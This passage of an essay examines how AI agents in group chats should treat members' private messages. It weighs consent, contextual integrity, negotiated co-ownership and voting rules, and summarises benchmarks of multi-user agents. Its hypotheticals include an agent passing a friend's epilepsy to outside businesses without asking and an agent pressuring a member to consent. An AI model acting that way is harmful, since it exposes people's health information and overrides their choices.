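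Membership also changes. If a ninth friend joins the chat, the chance of unanimity falls from 48% to 43%, and the group has to decide whether she can have the agent removed after eight people have accepted it. Requiring her to accept it seems fair enough if she hears about the agent before she joins, because she hasn't written anything yet. People who have left are in a worse position, because their messages may still be among the 2,000 and Ana can no longer reach them by asking in the chat.

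Requiring everyone to agree also creates many decisions. It saves Ana from having to guess what Ben wants, but it gives Ben another request to read. If each of the eight friends wants an agent, they have to make 56 decisions about one another's agents, and more whenever a product gains a new capability. Barocas and Levy doubt that privacy can depend this heavily on individual choice. In a passage that Ram quotes, they observe that people can scarcely look after their own privacy interests, and argue against burdening them with everyone else's as well.

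### What would count as agreement

Ben can't agree to an agent he doesn't know about, and a bare announcement doesn't tell him enough. He needs to know whether the agent will read old messages or only new ones, what it will keep, where the text will go and whom it can write to. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends that AI features in encrypted apps be off by default and require people to opt in. It also lists what makes meaningful consent difficult, including how finely people can choose, how clear the choice is, how to handle groups and how to manage consent over time. For example, consent given for this summer's trip should not still apply once Ana's agent can make phone calls.

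Ana may be unable to answer Ben's questions. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a hypothetical woman whose assistant asks how she feels after an argument with a relative the night before. She can't remember allowing its microphone to stay on. An owner who is this unsure of what her assistant picks up can hardly get informed consent from anyone else.

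The timing of a notice also matters. The Jerusalem Post asks what a notice that a conversation may be AI-assisted would do for someone who is already talking to a friend. It can at least make that person more careful from then on, but it comes too late for Ben, who would need to hear about the agent before it searches what he has already written.

Chloe's silence is harder to interpret, and the outcome depends heavily on how the group treats it. Suppose again that each of the seven has a 90% chance of being content with the agent, but only an 80% chance of answering Ana's question, whatever their opinion. The group then admits the agent 10% of the time if silence counts as refusal, and 56% of the time if it counts as consent. In both cases, all seven are actually content 48% of the time.

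On these numbers, reading silence as consent comes closer to what people want. But the calculation assumes that people are equally likely to answer whether or not they are happy with the agent. There are probably more people like Chloe, who dislike an agent but say nothing, than people who keep quiet out of enthusiasm. Ratikan and Shikida, whose work Humbert and colleagues describe, built a tool for groups to vote on sharing information on social networks, and they cautiously counted a failure to respond as a rejection. In their test with 24 participants, the tool made people feel that their privacy was better protected, but this doesn't show how often it would stop groups from sharing things that everybody was happy to share.

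People can also give an explicit yes without really agreeing. If Ana asks in the chat and six people reply with a thumbs-up, Chloe has to go along with the plan or spoil it in front of everyone. Research on photo sharing suggests that people avoid such confrontations. Besmer and Richter Lipford gave 17 people a tool for asking a friend to restrict who could see a photo. According to Humbert and colleagues, participants were less comfortable using it than removing their name from the photo, because it sent the friend an explicit request.

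Barocas and Levy describe an "adverse inference", one of their difference-based dependencies, in which someone's refusal to disclose something looks suspicious because most other people disclose it. Asking for consent can create the same problem for Ben. If he is the only one who says no, his friends may wonder what he's hiding, or remember what it is. An app could reduce the pressure by asking each member privately and telling Ana only whether everyone agreed. That would work fairly well among eight people, but in a chat of three, Ana would have only two people to suspect if someone refused.

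### People nobody can ask

Taken literally, the view that everyone affected must agree requires the consent of the sister whose divorce came up last spring. Ana may not have her number. Even if Ana does, asking would tell the sister that eight people, some of whom she may never have met, have a record of her divorce, and most people would rather not receive that request.

The sister's interests still matter even though she is hard to ask. Humbert and colleagues note that Facebook has combined what different users provide about one person into a "shadow profile", even for people who do not use Facebook. Many small disclosures can therefore expose an absent person, even if none of them looks important to the person making it. The sister may also be less able than Ben to protect herself through social pressure, because he can complain to Ana, while she may never learn that she has a reason to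 complain.

Defenders of unanimity could make the rule usable by limiting it to members of the chat. But it would then no longer be a rule about everyone affected, and they would need another reason to count Ben and leave out the sister. One possible reason is that Ben wrote the messages. That would give him a say over his own words, but it would not entitle him to agree on the sister's behalf to anything they reveal about her, so eight votes in favour of the agent would not settle what it may do with the story of her divorce.

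Kamleitner and Mitchell offer a way to deal with people in her position. As Humbert and colleagues summarise their framework, someone who is about to share data should realise that it is going to a third party, recognise that it affects other people who have rights, and respect those rights. Asking for consent is one way to show respect. The sender can also withhold the data or change it first, for example by making it anonymous. Ana could leave out the messages about the sister, who then wouldn't need to consent to anything, but it would be hard to find those messages among 2,000 without using the agent.

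### Agreeing to some uses and objecting to others

Much of the trouble with unanimity comes from asking people to accept or reject an agent as a whole. Ben might refuse an agent that reads and remembers everything, but not mind one that collects dates from messages written after today and deletes them after the trip. If a narrower request raised each friend's probability of agreeing from 0.9 to 0.99, all seven would agree 93% of the time, and all nineteen in the larger chat 83% of the time. The group could then require everyone's consent for the uses that worry people most, such as storing health information or writing to outsiders, and require less than full agreement for the rest.

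There is some evidence that people's willingness to compromise varies in this way. Such and Criado asked 50 participants how they would share photos in ten fictional situations where the people pictured might disagree, then compared the answers with several rules for settling the conflict. Humbert and colleagues report that a veto matched what people would accept better than a majority vote or letting the uploader decide. A method that accounted for how sensitive the photo was and how close people were to those who would see it did better still, matching over 80% of participants' concessions. That figure may not carry over to chats, because the situations were invented and a chat is harder to divide up than a set of photos.

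Another reply is to replace the consent requirement with a right to object. Ana could announce the agent, and anyone who disliked it could exclude their own messages without stopping the others from using it. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of allowing it, the agent could read messages from about six of them on average. Chloe could no longer shut out the friend with the screen reader, but she would still decide whether the agent could read her own messages.

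This rule is more workable, but one person's messages can reveal what another person wrote. If Ben excludes his message about epilepsy, the agent may still find Ana's reply asking whether he has had a seizure lately. The exclusion would have to cover replies and quotations, or at least information about Ben wherever it appears, and the agent may have to read a message before it can tell that the message is excluded.

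A right to object also puts the burden back on people like Chloe, who have to speak up or be included. It would help if she could object through a private setting instead of messaging the whole group. She would also need enough time to use it before the agent starts reading. A day's notice would probably be enough when a group is planning a holiday, but in a meeting that has already begun she may have only a few seconds.

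## The view that the conversation's own norms decide

On this view, the chat had unwritten rules about information before Ana thought of using an agent, and the agent has to follow them. For example, if Ben had a seizure on the trip, his friends would expect Ana to tell the paramedics that he has epilepsy, but they would be shocked if she mentioned it to the hotel receptionist for no reason. An agent working for Ana could do only what those expectations allow, even if she has authorised more.

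### Contextual integrity

The best-known theory of this kind is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech has developed over two decades. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) sought to explain what is wrong with tracking people in public, through security cameras or shopper cards, when they have not tried to keep anything secret. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own standards of justice. She argued that gathering and sharing information must suit the setting and follow its rules for how information is distributed.

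In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2009) argues that privacy is a right to live in a world where information mostly flows as people expect, and where those expectations support the purposes of social life. She rejects the idea that it is a right to control information about oneself or to keep it from others. On her view, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor hasn't given up any privacy.

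A norm about information has five parts, which Nissenbaum calls parameters:

- The sender passes the information on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The subject is the person it is about.
- The information type is what it concerns, such as health, salary or travel dates.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, in exchange for similar information, because the recipient needs it, by legal duty, for money, or with the subject's consent.

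People send and receive information in roles, so telling someone as a friend differs from telling the same person as an employer. A change in any one parameter of an information flow, such as the recipient's role, can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of ten people who each see what is in a shopper's cart on ten different occasions, which affects her privacy differently from one party recording and storing it all.

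In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out the test step by step. An evaluator identifies the social setting, describes the new flow by its five parameters, and compares it with the setting's norms. The analysis ends if the flow fits those norms, but the evaluator has to go further if it breaks one or if none covers it. A provider therefore can't argue that agents are too new for any rule to apply to them.

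Breaking an established norm counts against a new practice, but not conclusively. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because she takes them to be a compromise people have reached between different interests. Supporters of the new practice can overcome that presumption by showing that the practice is morally better. To judge this, an evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the setting.

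The purposes are the main difference between her theory and an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Patients who fear that their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. The purposes of friendship are harder to list, but they include looking after one another and being able to speak frankly. If Ben's friends learn that an agent may keep whatever they write, the next one to receive a diagnosis may not mention it, and the others won't know what to do in an emergency.

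### Why consent is not the test

Nissenbaum (2015) argues in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that consent is only one of many possible transmission principles, and that whether it is the right one depends on the other four parameters and on the setting. Many people think of privacy as control over information about oneself, which makes consent the obvious test, but Nissenbaum replies that such control is only one aspect of the right to privacy.

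Consent isn't always necessary. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials even if the patient objects. Nissenbaum accepts this exception to confidentiality because it serves the aims of health care, not simply because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Ana could tell the paramedics about Ben's epilepsy for a similar reason.

Consent is not always sufficient either, partly because people often can't know what they are agreeing to. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a "transparency paradox". A notice that covers every recipient and exception is too long for people to read or understand, while a short one leaves out details that could change their minds. Ana would face the same problem, since a one-line announcement leaves out what the provider keeps, and hardly anyone planning a holiday will read the full terms.

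In *On Notice*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2009) examined this problem in online advertising, where websites pass data to other companies that have their own privacy policies and can change them at short notice. They concluded that even requiring people to opt in would not make the system legitimate as long as meaningful notice remained illusory. Ana's agent probably involves far fewer companies than an advertising network, so a decent explanation is easier to give.

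People sign consent forms for surgery without fully understanding them. Nissenbaum thinks this works because patients can rely on doctors' training, licensing and professional oversight. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, add that reviewers must approve an unusual or risky treatment or study before anyone asks a patient to sign. The reviewers have rejected the worst options by then. If the same standard applied to AI agents, nobody would ask the eight friends to approve one that sold their medical details.

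Barocas and Nissenbaum also point out that a few people's consent can expose many others, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". The retailer Target learned which purchases suggested pregnancy by studying customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among customers who hadn't told it they were pregnant. An agent couldn't learn much this way from eight friends, but a provider with access to millions of chats could, and Chloe's refusal wouldn't prevent it from making guesses about her.

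Some still use consent as the test. *Beyond Notice and Choice* defines informational privacy as the ability to determine for oneself when and how others may collect and use one's information, and holds that this requires a broad enough ability to give or withhold free and informed consent. Ben probably feels the same way, since it is his illness and he would like to choose who hears about it.

Nissenbaum is more sympathetic to this feeling than her criticism suggests. She allows that the designer of an app for friends might justifiably rely on the subject's consent as the only transmission principle. The trip chat is close to that case, but her concession assumes a limited and known set of circumstances, and an agent may bring a company into the conversation. Her concession also concerns only the subject's consent, so it is closer to a right to object than to a rule of unanimity.

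### Ben's message before and after the agent

Applying the theory to this group requires some assumptions about what its members expect. Suppose Ben told his friends about his epilepsy so that they could help if he had a seizure, and they all understood that they shouldn't repeat it outside the group without a good reason. Ana's agent then reads the message using a model on the provider's servers, stores it, and mentions Ben's epilepsy to a diving company while booking activities.

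| | Ben writes the message | Agent reads it | Agent stores it | Agent tells the diving company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ben | Ana | Ana, through the agent | Ana, through the agent |
| Recipient | Seven friends | Provider | Provider | Diving company |
| Subject | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Information type | Health | Health | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to keep him safe | For planning the trip, without notice to Ben | For any later use by Ana | As part of a booking, without asking Ben |

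When the agent reads the message, the most important change is the recipient, because Ben told seven friends about his health and now a company has the information too. The sender and the transmission principle also change, because Ana passes the message on without Ben's knowledge. These changes depart from the norm. An agent that ran entirely on Ana's phone and kept nothing would add no recipient, so it would probably stay within the norm.

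Ana has a reasonable defence when the agent uses Ben's message to plan a safer trip, because Ben told his friends about his epilepsy so that they could protect him. That purpose seems enough to justify letting the agent read the message if Ben knows about it and the provider doesn't keep the text. It doesn't justify sending the message to the provider when Ana has only asked for the cheapest flights, because his epilepsy is irrelevant to that request.

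Storing the message in the agent's memory changes the transmission principle, even if no one new is involved, because Ana can now use the information for purposes unrelated to the trip. All eight phones already store the chat, but a friend would have to search for the message there, whereas the agent's memory holds it as a standing fact about Ben. Keeping it until the friends return home could help them. After that, storing it fails the test unless Ben agrees, because it is no longer needed for the trip and Ana can easily ask him again next year.

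This case also shows a weakness in the five parameters, which describe how information passes from one party to another but not what the recipient later does with it. The table gets around this by including the purpose in the transmission principle. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a separate parameter for use. US privacy rules for health and finance often mention use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The change would suit agents well, because a provider may receive the same message either to plan one trip or to build a lasting profile.

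When the agent writes to the diving company, the recipient changes again, to a business outside the group, and the agent breaks the confidence in which the original message was shared. The company has a strong reason to know, since a seizure underwater can be fatal. But Ben could tell the company himself or decide not to dive, and there is plenty of time to ask him, so the agent should get his consent first. It would be absurd to wait for his consent while he was having a seizure. A hotel booking gives the agent no comparable reason to mention epilepsy.

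If the agent instead tells the group that it left out a club because of Ben's epilepsy, the recipients are almost the same people he originally told. The sender is different, and Ben no longer chooses when the subject comes up. This is a much smaller departure, but it still isn't justified, because the agent could have left out the club without mentioning his epilepsy.

### The same test for travel dates

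Suppose Chloe has written that she can't travel between June 12 and 14. When the agent reads this, it becomes a new recipient, as it did with Ben's message. But Chloe wrote her message to help somebody plan the trip, and the new flow serves that purpose without any obvious disadvantage to her. Passing the group's final dates to a hotel needs no special justification, because anyone booking rooms has to do it. Storing her availability until the booking is complete is fine too.

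The agent may therefore use Chloe's dates in almost all the ways it may not use Ben's illness, even though the software and Ana's permissions are the same. This distinction would not arise if Ana alone decided what the agent could do, or if the group held a single vote on the agent.

Even an ordinary type of information can reveal something sensitive, though. A person's unavailable dates may reveal a religious holiday or a course of hospital treatment. If Ben has said that he can't drive, avoids night flights and dislikes clubs, an agent that hasn't read the message might still guess that he has epilepsy. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold ordinary data does not automatically extend to a more revealing fact inferred from it. She also thinks that what the data can reveal may justify stricter limits on the data itself. Ana's agent should therefore treat its guess about Ben as health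 information.

None of this fully answers Chloe's objection, because she may simply dislike talking to her friends in front of software, even if she doesn't care who sees her dates. Contextual integrity is a theory of information flows, so it applies to that dislike only indirectly, for example if the agent's presence makes the friends less open with one another.

### Whether there are norms for agents yet

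Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, argues that contextual integrity (CI) fails when a technology changes the norms and values an evaluator would use to judge it. The old norms no longer fit and new ones have not yet formed, so Prégent thinks the theory can assess such technologies only in hindsight.

Evaluators could borrow norms from a similar setting, but the choice of comparison may decide the result. Nissenbaum compared web searches with library searches and concluded that search companies should keep them strictly confidential. Prégent objects that newspapers and television are also public sources of information, and that comparing the web with them could have led to a much more lenient conclusion. The same problem arises with Ana's agent, which may read everything if it is like a notebook but very little, until the others have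 accepted it, if it is like a stranger joining the chat.

However, Prégent accepts that when virtual assistants enter an established setting such as health care, evaluators can judge them by that setting's existing norms. The eight friends had a friendship and a chat before they had an agent, so this concession covers much of what Ana's agent does. Their existing norms are clear enough to rule out telling a hotel about Ben's epilepsy, but much less clear about how long software should keep what a friend once said.

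For cases without a precedent, Nissenbaum recommends starting with the purposes and values of the activity and deriving suitable norms from them. The comparison above dealt with storage this way. This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent counts as a notebook or a stranger, but it leaves more to the evaluator's judgement.

### Whether old norms deserve the benefit of the doubt

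A presumption in favour of established norms can protect bad ones. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), van de Poel points out that a norm may survive because it suits the powerful, and that a technology can strengthen an existing injustice without breaking any norm. Suppose a manager already reads everything in a work channel. An agent that lists each employee's complaints for him uses only messages he could already read, so an evaluator might see nothing new. Nissenbaum's account of inference partly answers this, because a list of who complains most is a different type of information from the individual messages.

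The presumption can also be hard on people whom the existing norms serve badly. Everyone in the trip chat has always had to read it for themselves, which is exhausting for the friend who uses a screen reader. If that counts as an established norm, the presumption works against her agent. The agent should still be allowed, because helping all eight friends take part is one of the purposes of planning together, but she shouldn't have to win an argument before she can follow the conversation.

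Elizabeth O'Neill argues that people who don't understand why a norm exists should be careful about removing it, because it may serve a purpose they have not noticed. In a reply to O'Neill, van de Poel expresses some sympathy with this view but argues that changing norms too slowly can sometimes be the greater danger. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find her trust in settled norms naive, and hopes that the evaluation will expose unjust conventions as well as protect good ones.

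In a few years the presumption could favour agents. Prégent relays a worry from the legal scholar Lisa Austin that once a society is used to public surveillance, contextual integrity can no longer explain why it is wrong. If agents that read whole message histories become common before anyone objects, their supporters could claim that such access is now the norm. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that a company's business model should define the context, so a provider can't create a legitimate norm just by shipping a default setting. But people get used to defaults, and it may be difficult to tell whether they endorse a norm or have merely stopped resisting it.

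### Chats that mix friends, work and family

Suppose one of the eight friends is also Ben's manager. Ben told him about the epilepsy as a friend, but they also discuss work in the chat. Van de Poel argues that social media blur the boundaries between friendship, work and public debate, so that people no longer know which norms apply. Group chats can do the same.

Nissenbaum describes time on social networks as a mixture of personal, political and professional life. She looks for the relevant norms in the activity behind each exchange, and doesn't treat the platform itself as a context. On that approach, the trip chat doesn't need a single set of rules. Ben's message belongs to the friendship, and a message about next week's shift belongs to work. If the manager's agent copies Ben's message into the manager's notes on staff, the recipient has changed from a friend to an employer, even though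 he is the same person.

This works well for messages that clearly belong to one setting. But Ben's message "I can't come on Friday, I'm still exhausted from the hospital" might concern the trip, his health and his job. A considerate manager who is also Ben's friend can leave it out of a decision at work. An agent connected to both the manager's private messages and his work files may have no reliable way to tell whether he is acting as a friend or as a manager. When the setting is unclear, it would be safer for the agent to follow the stricter norm, although it might then ask for permission more often than anyone wants.

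Van de Poel also asks whether technologies should blur these boundaries at all. An agent that searches all of its user's accounts at once blurs them more than a group chat does, because it can bring facts from the chat into work unrelated to friendship.

### When members disagree about the norm

Ana may believe that anything in the chat can be used to plan the trip, while Chloe believes the chat is only for the eight of them. Both could sincerely claim to be describing the group's norms. Prégent, drawing on the sociologist James Rule, argues that even reasonable observers are unlikely to agree on which norm should prevail. After the September 11 attacks, for example, American librarians' code called for keeping borrowing records strictly confidential, while the USA Patriot Act allowed the government access to them. Someone who cared most about security could have chosen the Act's rule and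 reached the opposite verdict from Nissenbaum's.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis worries that such arguments would favour well-funded companies that appear in court often, because a theory with five parameters and several kinds of value gives lawyers a lot to dispute. He therefore expects that even neutral judges applying the theory would gradually shrink privacy protection, though he allows that every other available theory may be worse. The friends aren't going to court, but a provider has a similar advantage over them because it can describe its agent as a mere tool and build that description into the product.

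The disagreement is probably narrower than it seems. Ana and Chloe would both object if the agent told a hotel about Ben's epilepsy, and neither is likely to mind if it counts who is free in June. Full descriptions also reduce disagreement. Nissenbaum reports that two large studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin found that people respond to all five parameters, and that a description that omits some of them is ambiguous, so people may interpret it differently. Ana and Chloe might therefore agree more often about "an agent that sends our dates to a company and deletes them in July" than about "an agent". Surveys can also show what members of such groups expect.

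They might still disagree about whether the agent may search the old messages at all. Contextual integrity gives them better questions to argue about, but no procedure for settling the argument. Unless the group has a way to decide together, Ana's opinion will prevail because she controls the agent's settings.

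## The view that the group should decide together

On this view, the eight friends are jointly responsible for what is in their chat, so they should decide together what an agent may do with it. They could vote, bargain or put somebody in charge. Ana couldn't admit an agent by herself, and Chloe couldn't veto one, as she could if everyone had to agree.

### Confidants as co-owners

Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management describes how people handle one another's secrets. Petronio and Reierson (2009) explain in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* that people believe they own private information about themselves and have a right to control it. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner and takes on some responsibility for the information. Ideally, the co-owners then negotiate rules for passing it on. Often they don't, or someone breaks the rules,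 which leads to what the theory calls "boundary turbulence".

The information about Ben's epilepsy has therefore had eight owners since he wrote to the group. According to the theory, they need to settle who else may know about it, how much those people may learn, and how far each friend may decide alone. Bringing in an agent raises all three questions. The agent's provider may be a new confidant, the agent might need only "no night flights" and not the diagnosis, and Ana may or may not be entitled to decide these matters without asking the others.

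Good intentions don't remove the need to negotiate. Petronio and Reierson give the example of a girl who tells her older sister that she is pregnant. The older sister thinks their parents need to know, but telling them may cause a serious conflict even if she means to help. Ana could make the same mistake if she shows Ben's message to an agent because she wants to keep him safe.

Another of their cases is closer to what an agent does. A patient changed doctors and found that the new doctor could open her old test results on a computer. Nobody had gossiped about her, and the doctor had a legitimate reason to look, but she was unhappy that he hadn't asked and wondered what else everyone could read. Ben might react similarly if Ana's agent brought up a message he wrote two years ago.

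The theory also allows for confidants with a limited role. People tell a bank about their finances because they need its services, and they expect it to use the information only to provide those services. The friends could likewise treat the agent's provider as a confidant for the trip only.

Negotiated rules seem to help. Petronio and Reierson cite a study by Golish in which stepfamilies with clear rules about what to tell the parent living elsewhere had fewer conflicts. But Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, report that research is inconsistent on whether people who receive private information follow the rules its owner sets. Software could enforce some rules more reliably than friends do, if the friends have agreed on them.

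Communication privacy management mainly describes what people believe and do, so it can't show by itself that the group ought to decide. It also doesn't give all eight friends an equal say over Ben's illness. Petronio and Child distinguish the information's owner from "authorized co-owners", whom the owner expects to follow the owner's rules. A vote on whether the agent may post in the chat is therefore easier to justify than a vote on what it may do with Ben's diagnosis.

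### Voting rules for shared photos

Social networks faced a similar problem with photos that show several people, because only the person who uploaded a photo could decide who saw it. Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, designed a system in which everyone connected with an item can vote on who may see it. The votes can be combined in several ways:

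- Under owner-overrides, the owner's vote decides.
- Under full consensus, one refusal is enough to block access.
- Under majority rule, the larger side wins. Stricter versions require more than two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes.
- Under the sensitivity rule, each person also rates how sensitive the item is, from 0 to 1. The system permits access only if the share of yes votes is greater than the average rating.

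Suppose six of the eight friends would let the agent read both kinds of message, while Ben and Chloe refuse. The share of yes votes is 6/8, or 0.75. On average, the friends rate the sensitivity of travel dates at 0.4 and that of health information at 0.8.

| Rule | Travel dates | Health information |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-overrides, with Ana as owner | Permit | Permit |
| Full consensus | Deny | Deny |
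| Majority | Permit | Permit |
| Votes against sensitivity | Permit, because 0.75 is more than 0.4 | Deny, because 0.75 is less than 0.8 |

Only the sensitivity rule treats the two kinds of information differently, and it does so without a separate health policy. Seven yes votes out of eight (0.875) would have been enough to let the agent read the health messages.

However, the average can hide how much the information matters to the person it is about. Suppose Ben rates his epilepsy message 1, while the other seven think it matters little and rate it 0.25. The average is only 0.34, and the six yes votes easily exceed it. Hu and colleagues allow some people's votes to count for more. If the same weights apply to the ratings, Ben's weight would have to be at least 4.25 times anyone else's to block access. It would be simpler to let him decide about that message himself.

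A smaller problem is that if all eight people rate an item 1, the formula denies access even when all eight vote yes. Another is that Hu and colleagues describe majority rule as requiring more yes votes than no votes, but their formula for it permits access in a tie, which is quite likely in a group of eight. Denying access in a tie would be safer, because the friends can vote again later but can't take back what a provider has already received.

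Calling Ana the owner was also a simplification. In the original system, the owner is the person in whose online space an item appears, but a group chat is nobody's personal space. Ana is closer to what Hu and colleagues call a disseminator, someone who shares an item from another person's space. They use a stricter rule for this case, in which the disseminator and the people originally connected with the item must both permit access, so the disseminator can add restrictions but can't remove any. In the chat, this rule would let Ana hide messages from her agent, but not show it messages the group had decided to withhold.

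Hu and colleagues built a version for Facebook photos and tried it with 35 people. Participants liked it much more than Facebook's own controls and felt it gave them more control. But they had first watched a video explaining the idea, and their tasks were to choose settings for photos. The results suggest that people like having a say, but the study doesn't show how people feel after losing a vote.

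### Giving way

Friends deciding whether to post a photo usually give way to the one who minds more, rather than voting. Such and Criado's *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2015) cites evidence that people very often negotiate over shared items, and criticises systems that always combine everyone's preferences in the same way, such as by a veto. Such and Criado instead try to predict the concessions people would make in a particular situation. In the photo-sharing study described earlier, their method matched people's choices more often than fixed rules did.

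This approach suits the trip fairly well. Ana can find flights without knowing about Ben's epilepsy, so she would probably give up access to that message once she knew he minded. Chloe might let the agent use her dates if it stayed out of the rest of the conversation. Both outcomes are better than a vote, because somebody would have to lose the vote.

A system that predicts concessions could be unfair to people who concede too easily, though. If Chloe usually gives in because she hates arguments, software that learns this pattern will predict that she will give in next time too. It would be better to use predictions to suggest a compromise and then ask her.

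A chatbot might ask the group for consent. *On the Potential of Mediation Chatbots for Mitigating Multiparty Privacy Conflicts* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2023) describes one designed to mediate between people who disagree about sharing something online. The researchers tested it in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the software. Their project page, UNIL's *Multiparty Privacy Conflicts* (2020, since updated), reports that the design led people to collect consent, use middle-ground solutions and have clearer conversations.

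Ana's own agent would be a poor choice to ask Ben for access to his messages. It would be acting for Ana, who wants that access, and a persuasive agent could pressure him to agree. The messaging app could show Ben a more neutral request.

### An agent with eight principals

If the friends adopt an agent together, all eight may become its principals, and they may give it incompatible instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically. An action gives each person i a benefit U_i, which can be negative, and each person has a weight w_i that reflects their priority. The agent should choose the permitted action with the highest weighted total, w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + … + w_8U_8.

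The word "permitted" matters because adding up benefits alone could justify sharing someone's private information. Suppose that telling a hotel about Ben's epilepsy saves each of the other seven friends 1 unit of trouble and harms Ben by 5 units. With equal weights the total is +2, so an agent that considered only the total would tell the hotel. Yang and colleagues prevent this with firm limits on who may receive private information, and on granting a lower-ranked person's request over a higher-ranked person's conflicting one.

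But the model doesn't set the weights or the limits. The researchers supply them in the tests, and the friends would have to choose their own before the agent could follow them. The mathematics therefore covers only how to carry out a decision the group has already made.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in simulated workplaces, where employees' authority ranged from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives. In the first task, people gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which to accept and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive might want to halt work on a new product while an engineer wanted to continue and blog about it. In the second task, the model had to give confidential information to authorised people and withhold it from others, some of whom lied about their authority or pressured the model. In the third, which is most like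 planning the trip, it had to find a meeting time for several people of equal standing.

The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models. The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts an instruction it should reject or rejects one it should accept.

| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Kept information from unauthorised people | Helped authorised people | Found a valid meeting time |
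|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These models were already good at deciding whose instructions took priority when they were given a ranking, but much worse at arranging a meeting. Even GLM-5.3, the best of the 26, failed a fifth of the time, and some weaker models settled on a time before asking everyone when they were free.

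Most models also carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones. It is unclear whether the conflict itself caused the lower accuracy, because the conflicting cases may have contained harder instructions. When the researchers gave four other models those cases again with only a top-ranked person's request, two improved, GPT-5.2 did about the same, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got worse by 7 points.

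A similar comparison for meetings gave a more consistent result. When a single organiser spoke for everyone and answered from their calendars, all four models succeeded more often, by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when people's availability was known from the start. Although the gain was large for every model, the exact success rates aren't very reliable, because they fell by up to 28 points when a weaker AI model played the human participants.

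This suggests that the friends should separate setting limits on the agent from giving it instructions. They can decide together what it may read and whom it may tell, and then let Ana instruct it within those limits. That way, all eight have authority over the agent without each having to direct it.

### Enforcing the group's rules outside the model

A group could also enforce its limits with ordinary software instead of relying on the model to remember them. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) presents a system that looks up each person's permissions before the model runs, writes a separate reply for each person, and checks every reply for forbidden terms before sending it. In the confidentiality tests from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the system scored a perfect 1.000 for privacy with all four models tested.

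That score is weak evidence that the filter prevents leaks. The filter blocks replies that contain a listed term, and the test counts a leak only when a reply contains one of the same terms, so the filter was almost certain to pass. If the list contained only the word "epilepsy", the agent could write "Ben has seizures" and the test would not count it as a leak.

Writing separate replies did little for privacy. Before the filter was applied, the DeepSeek model's replies scored 0.932 for privacy, compared with 0.926 for an ordinary agent using the same model. But authorised people got what they asked for far more often, with a score of 0.989 compared with 0.597. At least in simulations, the system seems to be a good way of applying permissions that somebody has already set, but it can't help if the friends disagree about what those permissions should be.

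### The administrator who decides for everyone

Whoever chooses the voting rule may be able to decide the outcome. In the system that Hu and colleagues built, the photo's owner could pick the rule, assign the weights and exclude anyone suspected of acting maliciously. An owner who expected to lose a majority vote could switch to the owner-overrides rule. The others could complain, but they could not vote on which rule to use.

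Chat administrators could have the same kind of power over agents. This has some merit in a club with 300 members, where voting on every agent would be unworkable and members may be able to replace an administrator they dislike. It makes less sense among eight friends, where the administrator is probably just the person who created the chat.

One compromise is to let an administrator restrict an agent's access but not expand it. The administrator could then remove a misbehaving agent immediately, but would need the group's approval to let an agent read old messages. This would still give the administrator too much power over a member who relies on an agent to follow the conversation, so the group should also be able to overrule the administrator's refusal to allow an agent.

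Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent's users be able to contest its decisions, and that authority come from an explicit policy based on grounds such as ownership, delegation or consent. Delegation fits the trip well. If the friends ask Ana to plan it and agree that she may use an agent to do so, they give her authority that she didn't get just by installing the software.

Whoever controls the membership can also influence a vote. Hu and colleagues worry that people could tag themselves in a photo to outvote those who are really in it. In a chat, an administrator facing a four-to-four tie could add two friendly newcomers and win by six to four. If the vote is about old messages, the group could prevent this by counting only votes from people who were members when those messages were written.

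### When the majority outvotes Ben

A majority vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. Six friends who would find an agent slightly convenient can outvote Ben, who might lose a job if the wrong person learned about his epilepsy.

Economists have tried to solve this problem by asking people how much an outcome is worth to them. Hu and colleagues report that Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci applied one such method, the Clarke tax, to shared content on social networks. The option with the highest total value wins, and anyone whose answer changes the result pays for the loss this causes the others.

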